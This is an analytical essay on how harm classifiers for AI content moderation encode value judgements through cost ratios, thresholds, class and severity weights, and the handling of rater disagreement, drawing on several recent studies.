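The formula for the threshold that minimises expected loss treats p as the probability that an item is harmful. Some labels concern facts that someone could check. If three out of ten engineers think a file is malware, 0.3 may be a reasonable first guess at the probability, and someone can run the file in isolation to find out. But when three out of ten people think a joke about a religion is harmful, 0.3 is only the share who think so, and asking ten thousand more people would make that figure more precise without turning it into a probability of harm.

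Yadav uses the share of raters as a probability when calculating costs, but describes this as a modelling choice. When raters split evenly, the 0.5 reflects a disagreement about values, not an even chance that removing the comment is objectively wrong.

A threshold on such a score works as a voting rule. At 0.2, the system blocks anything that more than a fifth of raters would call harmful. The cost ratio that produces this threshold is 4, and here it weighs raters' votes rather than two kinds of factual mistake. Allowing the prompt overrides the three raters who called it harmful, while blocking it overrides the seven who called it harmless. Each "harmful" vote counts as much as four "harmless" votes, so the three outweigh the seven by 12 to 7. A ratio of 1 would give an ordinary majority vote, which the three would lose by 3 to 7.

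How large a minority should be able to block something is a political question, and the answer can reasonably vary with the setting. A fifth of raters may be enough to keep a crude joke out of a children's app but far too few to suppress an argument about immigration. The vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A rater who finds an item slightly distasteful and one who finds it terrifying each add a tenth to the score.

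### What people disagree about

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement directly in *PLURIHARMS* by having 100 Americans each rate the same 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0 to 100, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle at the bottom and a request for help with trafficking children at the top. The researchers started with 5,692 existing prompts and used a language model to write eleven versions of each, from benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150, favouring the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. Ratings did vary most for prompts written to have a medium to fairly high level of harm. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

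A prompt's content influenced its ratings much more than the rater's identity did. In a statistical model, features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving direct physical danger, harm to children or crime, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. A classifier trained on these ratings would tend to reproduce that ranking.

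Raters' traits alone accounted for only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Ratings were higher among people who had experienced more abuse online or who used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Li and colleagues consider the effect small but systematic, and point out that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which leaves less for traits to explain. Even so, judging by these percentages, a developer probably could not predict much about how someone judges harm from their demographic group.

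Knowing some of a person's earlier ratings helps more. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 example ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict an individual's ratings of the remaining 50. Its predictions were off by 25.4 points on average when the examples were averages across all raters, and by 19.6 points when they were that individual's own ratings. WildGuard, a guard model that gives yes-or-no verdicts, was off by 40.3 points, slightly worse than random guessing at 38.6. Its verdicts count as either 0 or 100, so they are far from many ratings in the middle of the scale. Using its probabilities instead reduced the error to 36.4 points.

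Personalisation could work well for content that mainly affects the person who sees it. Someone who dislikes violent stories could have a stricter filter than someone who enjoys them. Personalisation cannot resolve disagreements about content that endangers other people, because a user who sees nothing wrong with asking how to make a bomb should not get a filter that allows it.

### What a majority vote discards

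HateXplain contains 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found split votes on about half of the posts. Among the 950 split posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had votes for both "hate speech" and "offensive" and none for "normal". All the raters of those posts disapproved of them but disagreed about whether they were hate speech. If a platform removes hate speech but allows offensive posts, changing one rater's vote can decide whether such a post stays up.

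The researchers then trained three versions of the same language model. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters and averaged those outputs to reach a decision. The first two were right on about 80% of the posts with unanimous labels but only about 58% of those with split labels. The third was right on 83% of the unanimous posts and 55% of the split ones.

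Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot repair the damage and that developers need to change how they collect labels, but their experiment gives this conclusion only limited support. Measuring accuracy requires one right answer per post, and here that answer is apparently the majority's. When two raters say "hate speech" and one says "offensive", a model that reproduces the soft label perfectly will still rank "hate speech" first, as would a model trained on majority labels. Soft labels can change decisions only when the threshold is not at the halfway point, as with the threshold of 0.2 above.

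Each model's confidence in its wrong answers is a better test of what the minority votes contribute. On posts where the votes were split between hate speech and offence, that confidence averaged 0.71 for the majority-trained model, 0.65 for the model with soft labels and 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. Majority voting had recorded 2–1 splits as certain labels, and the model trained on them was correspondingly overconfident.

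### Whose votes count

Keeping every annotator's vote still leaves out the views of people who were never asked. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) examined 501,540 judgements that 16,221 Americans made about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment had about five ratings, and the sample deliberately included many contested comments. After adjustment for differences between comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted removal 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all higher than the rate for white respondents.

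These gaps are modest, but Chen and Lee tested how they add up when a small group decides for everyone. They simulated thousands of 20-person moderation teams in which one randomly chosen member decided whether to remove each comment. They then calculated how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

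Matching the team to the population did not protect all groups equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, 10.6% to 13.5%, with all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried. When a majority vote of five people decided each comment, the required shares were higher, at roughly 70% for lesbian, gay and bisexual users and roughly 60% for Black users to get as much protection as white users. A group with distinctive standards usually loses a majority vote unless it is the majority.

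In the simulation, moderators make decisions directly, so a classifier trained on their labels might behave somewhat differently. The simulation also counts only the toxicity that people are spared, so a team could score well even if it removed a great deal of harmless speech, which some users would regard as a serious harm. Chen and Lee suggest that developers explicitly choose which groups a classifier should reflect, an approach called jury learning.

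Even after the groups are chosen, members of the same group may disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are words that members of a targeted group have adopted for their own use. They asked 21 people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs against their own community, including whether each post deserved reporting as hate speech. There were 100 posts per slur. Agreement on reporting was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

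Participants agreed only slightly more when they assumed that the author belonged to the community (0.18) than when they assumed the author did not (0.15). For two of the three slurs, Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was closer to their judgements about outsiders, so it probably treats many uses within a community as hostile. The study had so few participants, all recruited through organisations for AI researchers, that it can't establish what these communities believe. It does show that a developer can't learn a group's opinion just by hiring one or two of its members.

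### Using a model's confidence to find contested items

Collecting dozens of ratings for every item is expensive. If a classifier were unsure about the items on which people disagree, the system could send those items to human reviewers. Yadav tested this idea on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, using a cheap commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities.

The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04, practically zero. The model gave one sarcastic comment a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic. Its uncertainty was slightly worse than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that divided people most, though a little better than chance on the smaller sample of 435 comments. Yadav warns that a model can even be more confident where people disagree more, in which case a system that sends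 only uncertain items to reviewers would keep satire and coded language from the people best placed to judge them. The relationship measured here was closer to absent than reversed.

Asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, worked better. When its confidence was low on several of them, people had usually disagreed too, and the correlation rose to 0.60. The method failed on a set of hate speech from another platform. Specialised toxicity models didn't need it, because their ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement fairly well. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Llama Guard 3 takes its score from the probability of the word "unsafe", as guard models usually do. Calculating the score this way doesn't ensure that it matches the share of people who would object, so a developer would have to check it against human ratings.

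The Qwen team found its controversial items by measuring disagreement between models rather than between people. It had noticed that a model trained on a larger proportion of safe examples becomes more permissive, so it split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Each pair then classified the other half of the data, and the team applied the label "controversial" wherever the two models disagreed. This is a clever way to find items near the boundary of a policy, but an item that divides people will not get the label if the strict and lenient models agree about it.

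Even a perfect measure of disagreement would not show which decisions to hand over to people. Yadav assumed a penalty of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a human review. If raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review. With these penalties, human review has no advantage over removal for the comments that divide raters most. Someone who thinks contested speech deserves a human decision needs a reason that this calculation leaves out, such as fairness to the speaker.

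### Error, unclear instructions and grave harms

Some of the disagreement in these studies is surely error. Crowdworkers get tired, misread posts and miss jokes. If most of the disagreement were error, a majority vote would be a good way to remove it, and a split vote would be weak evidence of conflicting values.

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether raters were simply not paying attention. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the researchers divided the number of words both raters had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was above one half for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted identical words. Pairs who disagreed about the label overlapped about as much as pairs who agreed. Careless reading is therefore a poor explanation for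 most of these disagreements. Unclear instructions could still explain them, since two careful people can focus on the same insult but understand the word "hateful" differently. The researchers also concede that with three raters per post they cannot rule out error in any particular case.

In Chen and Lee's data, women asked for removal more often than men on the same comments, which random mistakes would not explain. Women rated those comments as no more toxic than men did, and the same was true of Asian respondents compared with white ones. These groups seem to differ partly over what a platform should do about toxicity, not only over how much of it they see. But the gap in removal requests between women and men is three percentage points, which leaves most individual disagreement unexplained.

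The study of reclaimed slurs is more vulnerable to the objection, because Chance and colleagues gave their participants no training, expecting people in the field to understand the task already. Better instructions might have raised agreement well above 0.06. In all of these studies, asking the same people to rate the same items again some weeks later would help to separate error from conviction, because a careless rater, unlike one with a settled view, will often contradict herself.

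Clearer instructions can make labels more consistent, and MLCommons wrote its guidance partly for that purpose. But raters who set aside their own views and follow a rule will agree with each other even if they disagree with it. High agreement among trained raters therefore shows that a policy is clear, but it is weak evidence that people accept the policy's account of harm.

People probably agree much more about the gravest harms, and the existing data are consistent with this. The ratings that Li and colleagues collected varied most below the top of the scale. However, they have little evidence about the top because they aimed to take only 3% of their 150 prompts, four or five, from the two most harmful levels. The overlap between policies also fits this view, since AILuminate, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard all cover violence, weapons and self-harm but differ over insults and sex.

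People who agree that a harm is grave can still disagree about which items contribute to it. Under AILuminate's policy, a response may describe how people have made nerve gas but may not enable anyone to make it. General information that anyone could find with a search engine is usually acceptable, but combining such information into a plan of action is not. Two chemists equally horrified by chemical weapons could read the same paragraph on the history of sarin and disagree about whether the policy allows it.

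## How much each error weighs: class and severity weights

Even if those two chemists agreed about every label, one might think that missing a recipe for sarin is a thousand times as bad as blocking a history lesson, and the other only fifty times. Plain cross-entropy has no place for either number. Engineers can add one by multiplying the loss on every harmful example by a class weight, w:

L = −[w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

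If w is 99, a harmful item with a score of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 99 × 2.303, or about 228. A harmless item with a score of 0.9 still incurs only 2.303.

### What the weight does to the score

Suppose the training data include many prompts that the classifier cannot tell apart, and a share q of them are harmful. If the model gives them all the score p, the average loss is:

−[w q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

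The slope of this expression is −wq/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives wq(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so the loss is lowest at:

p* = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

When w is 1, p* equals q, as with plain cross-entropy. When w is 99 and q is 0.01, both wq and 1 − q equal 0.99, so p* is 0.5. A system that blocks everything above 0.5 will therefore block any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An unweighted loss with a threshold of 0.01 would block the same prompts. The Equifax question, which scored 0.03 without weighting, would score about 0.75 and be blocked.

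The weight multiplies an item's predicted odds of being harmful by w, so blocking items that score above 0.5 treats missing a harmful item as w times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This holds for an ideal model that minimizes the weighted loss. Real models may not reach that minimum, and for them weighted training and a later change of threshold can lead to different decisions.

The two adjustments have the same effect, so they compound. Suppose two engineers each think a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One sets w to 99, and the other, unaware of this, lowers the threshold to 0.01. The system will then block anything with a chance of harm above about 1 in 9,800. That threshold is right only if a miss is 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, which neither engineer believes.

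### Rare classes and costly misses

Engineers often use class weights to correct for class imbalance, which seems unrelated to harm. If only 100 of 10,000 training examples are harmful, a model can get a fairly low total loss by giving everything a low score. A common remedy is inverse-frequency weighting, which sets w to the number of harmless examples per harmful one. Here w would be 99, and the two classes would count equally in training.

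An engineer who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would write the same formula and get the same model. If the system then blocks anything scored above 0.5, it treats a miss as 99 times as bad, whatever the engineer intended. If 1,000 of the 10,000 examples had been harmful, the weight would have been 9, and the system would have treated a miss as 9 times as bad. But collecting more examples of attacks doesn't reduce the damage a missed attack does to its victims.

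Balancing the training data has the same effect as weighting the classes, though no weight appears in the loss function. Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Lek and colleagues did, and blocks anything that scores above 0.5. If one item in 1,000 is harmful in use, and the items otherwise resemble the training data, this setup implies that missing a harmful item is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer who thought a miss was only 99 times as bad would have to give harmful examples about a tenth of the weight of harmless ones. To infer how much a developer cares about misses, a reader therefore needs the base rates in training and in use as well as the class weight.

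Inverse-frequency weights, though, add a judgement about harm only if they affect which items the system blocks. An engineer can use them to help training and then divide each item's odds by w, which in the ideal case recovers the true probability. Someone else can then set the threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does.

### A weight chosen for high recall

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a class weight for both purposes. Their classifier filters web text before a language model trains on it. The language model GPT-4o-mini graded sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the classifier learned to predict the grade. Because most pages were graded 0, the researchers multiplied the loss on all higher grades by a factor λ, which was 100 for their larger models.

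They included λ because unsafe pages are rare, but made it so large to favour recall on those pages over the overall F1 score. They explain that they mainly wanted to remove as much unsafe content as possible. Their training mixture has 30,000 ordinary web pages and 9,000 examples from toxic sources such as the forum 4chan. If nearly all of the ordinary pages were safe and nearly all of the examples from toxic sources were unsafe, a λ of about 3 would have balanced the two classes. On that assumption, the remaining factor of 30 reflects their preference for catching unsafe pages.

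This preference suited their purpose because a false alarm did little harm. They had a language model rewrite the pages flagged as unsafe instead of throwing them away. A page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They acknowledge that other applications might need a better overall F1 score.

However, the team released one of its larger classifiers to the public and hopes other developers will use it to filter their training data. Each false alarm is much more damaging to a developer who discards flagged pages or uses the classifier to screen customers' messages, and the people who chose the weight of 100 did not face that problem.

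### A separate weight for each harm

A single λ treats a page graded 1 and a page graded 5 alike. To distinguish between them, a developer can give each kind of harm, k, its own weight, w_k. Suppose an item has probability q_k of being an example of harm k, at most one harm applies to it, and q is the total probability that it is harmful. The same derivation as before gives:

p* = Σ w_k q_k / (Σ w_k q_k + 1 − q)

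Suppose two prompts each have a 2% chance of being harmful. The first might be an insult, which has a weight of 5, and the second might be a request for a nerve agent, which has a weight of 500. Their ideal scores are 0.09 and 0.91, so a threshold of 0.5 allows the first and blocks the second. The score combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone.

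Giving each hazard category its own weight seems closer to how people think about danger, but it requires many more judgements. A developer who used AILuminate's twelve hazard categories would need twelve weights instead of one. False alarms can differ in seriousness too, and Google DeepMind gives separate weights to those on ordinary traffic and those on security questions.

The grades on an existing severity scale may not work as weights, because they may establish only which harm is worse, not how much worse. On the scale that Anthropic used to grade agents' actions, leaking a company's source code is a 10 and deleting rows from a live database is a 7. Used as weights, these grades would make the leak only 1.4 times as bad as the deletion. A company could agree with both grades and still think the leak was a hundred times as bad.

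*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates each incident for several kinds of harm. The paper treats the severity levels from 1 to 5 as a ranking and counts the incidents at each level, without assuming that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. This is the cautious way to use such ratings, but a ranking alone doesn't determine how much weight a loss function should give each level.

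### SafetyAnalyst's 28 parameters

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out all their weights openly in *SAFETYANALYST*. Before their system judges a prompt, a language model lists who might be affected if a chatbot answered it, which actions might harm or benefit them, and what effects those actions might have. It rates each effect's likelihood as low, medium or high and its extent on four levels from minor to major. It also notes whether the effect would be immediate.

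When a user asks what caused the Rwandan genocide, one possible benefit is that they gain accurate information, which the model rates as highly likely. One possible harm is that the answer briefly upsets them, which the model rates as minor and unlikely.

A separate formula turns these ratings into a harmfulness score, H:

H = Σ γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy

The sum runs over every effect of every action on every person or group. Harmful effects raise the score and beneficial ones lower it, because W_action is −1 for a benefit. The term γ reduces the influence of benefits and of delayed effects. The formula has 28 adjustable parameters, each between 0 and 1:

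- 16 weights for kinds of harmful action, such as violence, privacy violations and defamation
- 2 for the likelihood of harmful effects
- 3 for their extent
- 5 for the likelihood and extent of benefits
- 2 discounts, for delayed effects and for benefits

The researchers fitted all of these to the labels of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a largely synthetic dataset, though someone could instead set them by hand to match a policy. The fitted system averaged an F1 of 81.2 on six public benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for the guard model WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4.

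The fitted weights are an odd account of how bad different harms are. Defamation has the largest weight, ahead of harm to children. Major effects count no more than "significant" ones, which are two levels less severe, and unlikely effects count for almost nothing. Someone worried about nerve agents would object most to the low weight on unlikely effects, since a small chance of a mass killing may matter more than a near-certain insult.

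The labels probably explain this. WildJailbreak marks a prompt as harmful or harmless but does not record how harmful it is, so the weights are fitted without direct information about severity. A kind of action gets a large weight if it helps to predict the label "harmful". If nearly all prompts that raised a risk of defamation had that label, a large weight on defamation would improve the predictions, even if everyone involved thought defamation was a fairly minor harm.

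In the fitted weights, a benefit counts for only 7.59% as much as a harm, so it takes about thirteen benefits to cancel one otherwise comparable harm. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues suspect that whoever labelled WildJailbreak gave too little credit to helpful answers. They say the parameters measure the "internal safety values of the annotators or LMs" (language models) that supplied the labels. The technical procedure of fitting the weights takes its value judgement from the labels, so a community that disagreed with that judgement would have to supply different labels.

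Choosing to add up all the harms and benefits is also a judgement, because many small harms can then outweigh a single grave one. The total also depends partly on how many affected groups the language model lists. The researchers concede that the sum is not ultimately enough for safe decisions, and that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them.

### Measuring severity with surveys

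If labels cannot supply the weights, perhaps researchers could ask people how bad each harm is. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. Each person saw a random half of them, described as posts on Facebook. For each post, participants could enter any amount for how much they would fine the person responsible and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

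Among Americans, imagery of child exploitation ranked as the worst harm and "engagement abuse", such as clickbait, as the mildest. Child exploitation imagery was almost 15 times as severe as engagement abuse when measured in money, but only 1.88 times as severe on the five-point scale. If a developer gave clickbait a weight of 10 and scaled the other weights to match, child exploitation imagery would get a weight of about 150 using the money measure and 19 using the five-point scale. A post with a 3% chance of containing such imagery would be blocked with the higher weight but allowed with the lower one.

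Jiang and colleagues prefer the money measure because a scale with a maximum cannot show how far the worst harms exceed the rest. This seems right, but their ratio of 15 depends on how they processed the answers. Because currencies and ideas of a large fine vary, they rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. If one participant's fines ranged from $10 for clickbait to $20 for child exploitation, and another's ranged from $10 to $10 million, both would have 0 for clickbait and 550,000 for child exploitation after rescaling. Rescaling therefore removes their disagreement about how much worse one harm is than the other, which is what a weight is meant to express.

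The order of harms is less sensitive to this problem, and it varied widely between countries. No two countries produced the same ranking. They agreed most about the worst and mildest harms and least about those in the middle, with the widest spread for marijuana sales. For posts that sexualise minors, the highest and lowest national rankings were 45 places apart. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each kind of harm got only about 100 ratings per country.

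Ratings on a fixed scale have a related weakness, because the same number from two people need not mean the same severity. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that some people use only the ends of a scale while others cluster around a few scores. Researchers often correct for this by shifting and stretching each person's scale, as Jiang and colleagues did, but Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that the differences are often too complex for such a correction. They instead test whether a rater gives higher scores to items that trained raters or the rest of the crowd judge more severe. This can identify people who use the scale informatively, but it does not convert their scores into a common unit.

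The difference between groups of raters also depends on the wording of the question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate AI-generated images for harm to themselves and harm to others. For harm to themselves, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For harm to others, it was 0.53. A developer setting severity weights from such ratings would have to decide which question to base them on.

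More recent surveys are larger or use more carefully defined scales, but they don't establish what the weights should be either. The Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) reports on a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries. Overall, 79% wanted platforms to remove incitements to violence (63% in the United States and 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia). Only 17% thought users should be free to post offensive content to criticise certain groups, compared with 29% in the United States. Like raters' votes, these figures show how many people object to something but not how strongly.

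In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. The study defined each level of severity with detailed descriptions of physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harms, such as damage to democracy. These descriptions make the answers easier to compare, but placing a financial loss and an injury on the same level treats them as roughly equal, and the people who wrote the scale made that judgement before any expert answered.

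### Disagreement about facts and about values

People may give different answers in such surveys because they hold different factual beliefs. Someone who thinks a rumour is true, for example, has a reason to leave it online. If most disagreements were of this kind, better information would bring people's weights closer together.

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) studied 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans to separate three possible sources of disagreement: different beliefs about what is true, a wish to protect headlines that help one's own side, and different preferences about removing false content at all. Each person saw two false political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and learned that fact-checkers had found both false.

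Democrats wanted to remove a false headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans were also more likely to call removal censorship (65% to 29%). Protecting one's own side explained only a little of these differences. Democrats supported removing 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own party, while Republicans made no such distinction.

Beliefs about the facts did not explain the gap either. Participants were told that the headlines were false but still rated about a fifth of them as accurate. When Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The result was similar for eight headlines that both parties rated about equally inaccurate. People who accept a fact-check may differ from those who reject it in ways the researchers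 did not measure, so none of these tests is conclusive alone, but their results are consistent.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, that partisan differences remained among people with accurate beliefs about the relevant facts. Holocaust denial was the only topic they studied on which beliefs converged across party groups. On that topic, the gap in support for removal was still 30%, according to Appel and colleagues.

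These disagreements fit poorly with the usual threshold formula, which assumes that correct decisions do no harm. Someone who regards removing a false headline as censorship considers the removal harmful even when the classifier is right about the headline, so more accurate scores would not change that person's mind.

Appel and colleagues surveyed people only about political headlines, so the gap could be smaller for other content or for decisions with real consequences. The gap may also change over time. They note that a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek found that Democrats had the stronger preference for protecting free speech. A developer who built the public's weights from that time into a classifier might now be enforcing views that both parties have abandoned.

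### Why an average needs a rule

Even if a survey could measure everyone's cost ratio perfectly, the developer would still have to combine the answers into one number. If the hospital puts the ratio at 500 and the security researcher puts it at 10, the average is 255. That gives a threshold of about 0.004, so the system blocks the Equifax question, which scores 0.03.

But the survey could have asked how many misses are as bad as one false alarm. The hospital would answer 0.002 and the researcher 0.1. These are the same opinions expressed the other way round, yet their average is 0.051. That corresponds to a cost ratio of 19.6 and a threshold of about 0.049, so the system now answers the question.

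| How the developer combines the two views | Cost ratio | Threshold | Equifax question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of false alarms per miss | 255 | 0.004 | Blocked |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 0.014 | Blocked |
| Average number of misses per false alarm | 19.6 | 0.049 | Answered |

The geometric mean, the square root of 500 × 10, is the same whichever way the survey question is worded, which is a good technical reason to prefer it to either average. But this doesn't show that the hospital and the researcher deserve an equal say, or that a compromise is fairer than letting the party with more to lose decide.

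With more people, someone also has to decide how much influence extreme answers should have. One person can dominate an ordinary average, while a median ignores how far the extremes lie from the middle. One participant in Jiang and colleagues' study proposed a fine of 10 to the power of 17. The researchers capped the top 5% of answers, a standard way to handle careless responses. But a person might sincerely enter an enormous fine for child exploitation to say that no amount of clickbait could ever be as bad, and capping the answer overrules that view.

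The result also depends on who gives the answers. Chen and Lee repeated their simulations of moderation teams with several ways of combining votes, from removing content when a majority of three moderators objected to removing it when any one of five did. Under all of them, a group tended to get more protection when more of its members were on the team.

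## Whether values can be kept out of training and left to the threshold

The hospital and the security researcher may not have to agree on a cost ratio before anyone trains the classifier. A developer could train it with an unweighted loss to estimate how likely each item is to be harmful, then give both the same scores. The hospital, with a cost ratio of 500, would block everything scoring above 1/501, or about 0.002. The researcher, with a ratio of 10, would block everything scoring above 1/11, or about 0.09. The Equifax question scored 0.03, so the hospital's system would block it and the researcher's would answer it.

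Elkan recommended this division of labour in 2001. He advised learning from the training set as given, then working out the best decision for each item from its estimated probability and the costs. This resembles Jeffrey's reply to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, with the classifier in the scientist's role. If it works, engineers can choose the loss function on technical grounds, and the argument about harm becomes one about the threshold, a single number that anyone can inspect and change without retraining the model. This is probably the strongest case for treating the loss as a purely technical choice.

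### Strictly proper losses

Leaving value judgements to the threshold requires a loss that is lowest on average when the model's score matches the probability of harm it has learned. Some natural-looking losses do not meet this requirement. Absolute error, for example, penalises each score by its distance from the label, which is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Suppose 30% of a group of prompts are harmful and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. Scoring every prompt 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while scoring every prompt 0 gives a penalty of only 0.3. Training on absolute error therefore pushes the score to 0, and it would do the same for a group in which 3% are harmful. The researcher would want to block the first group and allow the second, but no threshold can separate groups with the same score.

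If 30% of prompts are harmful, the average squared error at a score of p is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². Its slope is 2(p − 0.3), so the penalty is lowest at exactly 0.3. The same calculation works for any other share of harmful prompts, so squared error is strictly proper, like cross-entropy. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that among losses that raise the distance between score and label to some power, only squared error is strictly proper. They trace strict propriety to research on forecasting, where a strictly proper rule gives someone who predicts rain a reason to state the probability she believes.

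A hospital and a researcher may disagree about where to put the threshold, but both need scores that distinguish a 30% risk from a 3% one. This is a good technical reason to reject absolute error, because with yes/no labels the score that minimises it is 0 for both risks.

### When one classifier is better for everyone

Some choices between finished models also need no cost ratio. Suppose classifier A misses fewer harmful items than classifier B at every false-alarm rate. Whatever threshold someone prefers for B, some threshold for A gives the same number of false alarms and fewer misses. The hospital and the researcher would therefore both choose A, even though they would set different thresholds.

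The statistician David Blackwell developed a general form of this idea in 1953. In his ordering, one source of information ranks above another if every decision-maker could do at least as well with it, however they weigh the possible outcomes. An engineer who improves a classifier in this sense, perhaps with cleaner data or a larger model, doesn't have to take a side in any dispute about harm.

Many pairs of classifiers have no such ranking. Suppose A can run at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with 40% of harmful items missed, and B can run at a false-alarm rate of 5% with only 5% missed. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, B misses 35 fewer harmful items than A but raises about 485 more false alarms. Between these two settings, B is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital would choose B and the researcher would choose A.

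Even if classifier A has fewer misses than classifier B at every false-alarm rate, that comparison only counts errors, regardless of their kind or whom they affect. A might catch many more insults than B but miss more recipes for nerve agents, or its false alarms might fall mostly on people who write in one dialect. Someone who cares about those differences could reasonably prefer B. For everyone to prefer A, it would have to do at least as well as B on each kind of harm and for each group of people, which is much harder than having fewer misses overall.

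Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared changing the mix of training examples, changing the costs and moving the threshold. All three only moved the classifier along the same ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-alarm rate. A better trade-off between misses and false alarms would be a technical reason to add costs during training, but the data used for this comparison showed no such benefit.

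### Adding costs during training or afterwards

Engineers who weight some errors more heavily in the loss often hope that the model will concentrate on what matters most to the people it serves. *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper by the economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx, argues that this can backfire. In their analysis, a classifier learns how probable each label is, then uses what it has learned to choose a score to report. Class weights lead it to choose the right score, but they can weaken its incentive to learn.

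Weighting harmful examples heavily can reduce how much a model's loss falls when it learns to distinguish between prompts. Suppose 45% of a group of prompts are harmful, and a model could learn to split the group into two equal halves, one 30% harmful and the other 60% harmful. With plain cross-entropy, the ideal score changes from 0.45 to 0.3 for one half and 0.6 for the other, and the average loss falls by 0.046. If harmful examples instead have 99 times the weight of harmless ones, with the two weights scaled to average one, the ideal score is 0.988 before the split, and 0.977 and 0.993 after it. Because the scores barely change, the loss falls by only 0.002, about 22 times less than with plain cross-entropy. Making both weights larger would not help, because engineers would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

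But the paper acknowledges that weights can strengthen the incentive when probabilities are extreme. If the group is 1.05% harmful and the model splits it into halves that are 0.1% and 2% harmful, the loss falls by 0.0053 without weights and 0.0060 with them. This exception matters for safety classifiers because someone with a cost ratio of 99 uses a threshold of 0.01. She needs the model to tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk, but not 30% from 60%, since the system blocks both of those. For her, the weights mostly reduce the incentive to learn distinctions she doesn't need.

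The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theory. Autor and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and treated one disease as 99 times as important as the other classes. They put this weight into the training loss in one version, and in another they trained with plain cross-entropy and used the same weight to adjust the finished model's predictions. They ran each version five times and measured the weighted loss, which weighted training is supposed to minimise, on images that the network had not trained on. They did the same with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, emphasising the hardest class in each.

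| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 |

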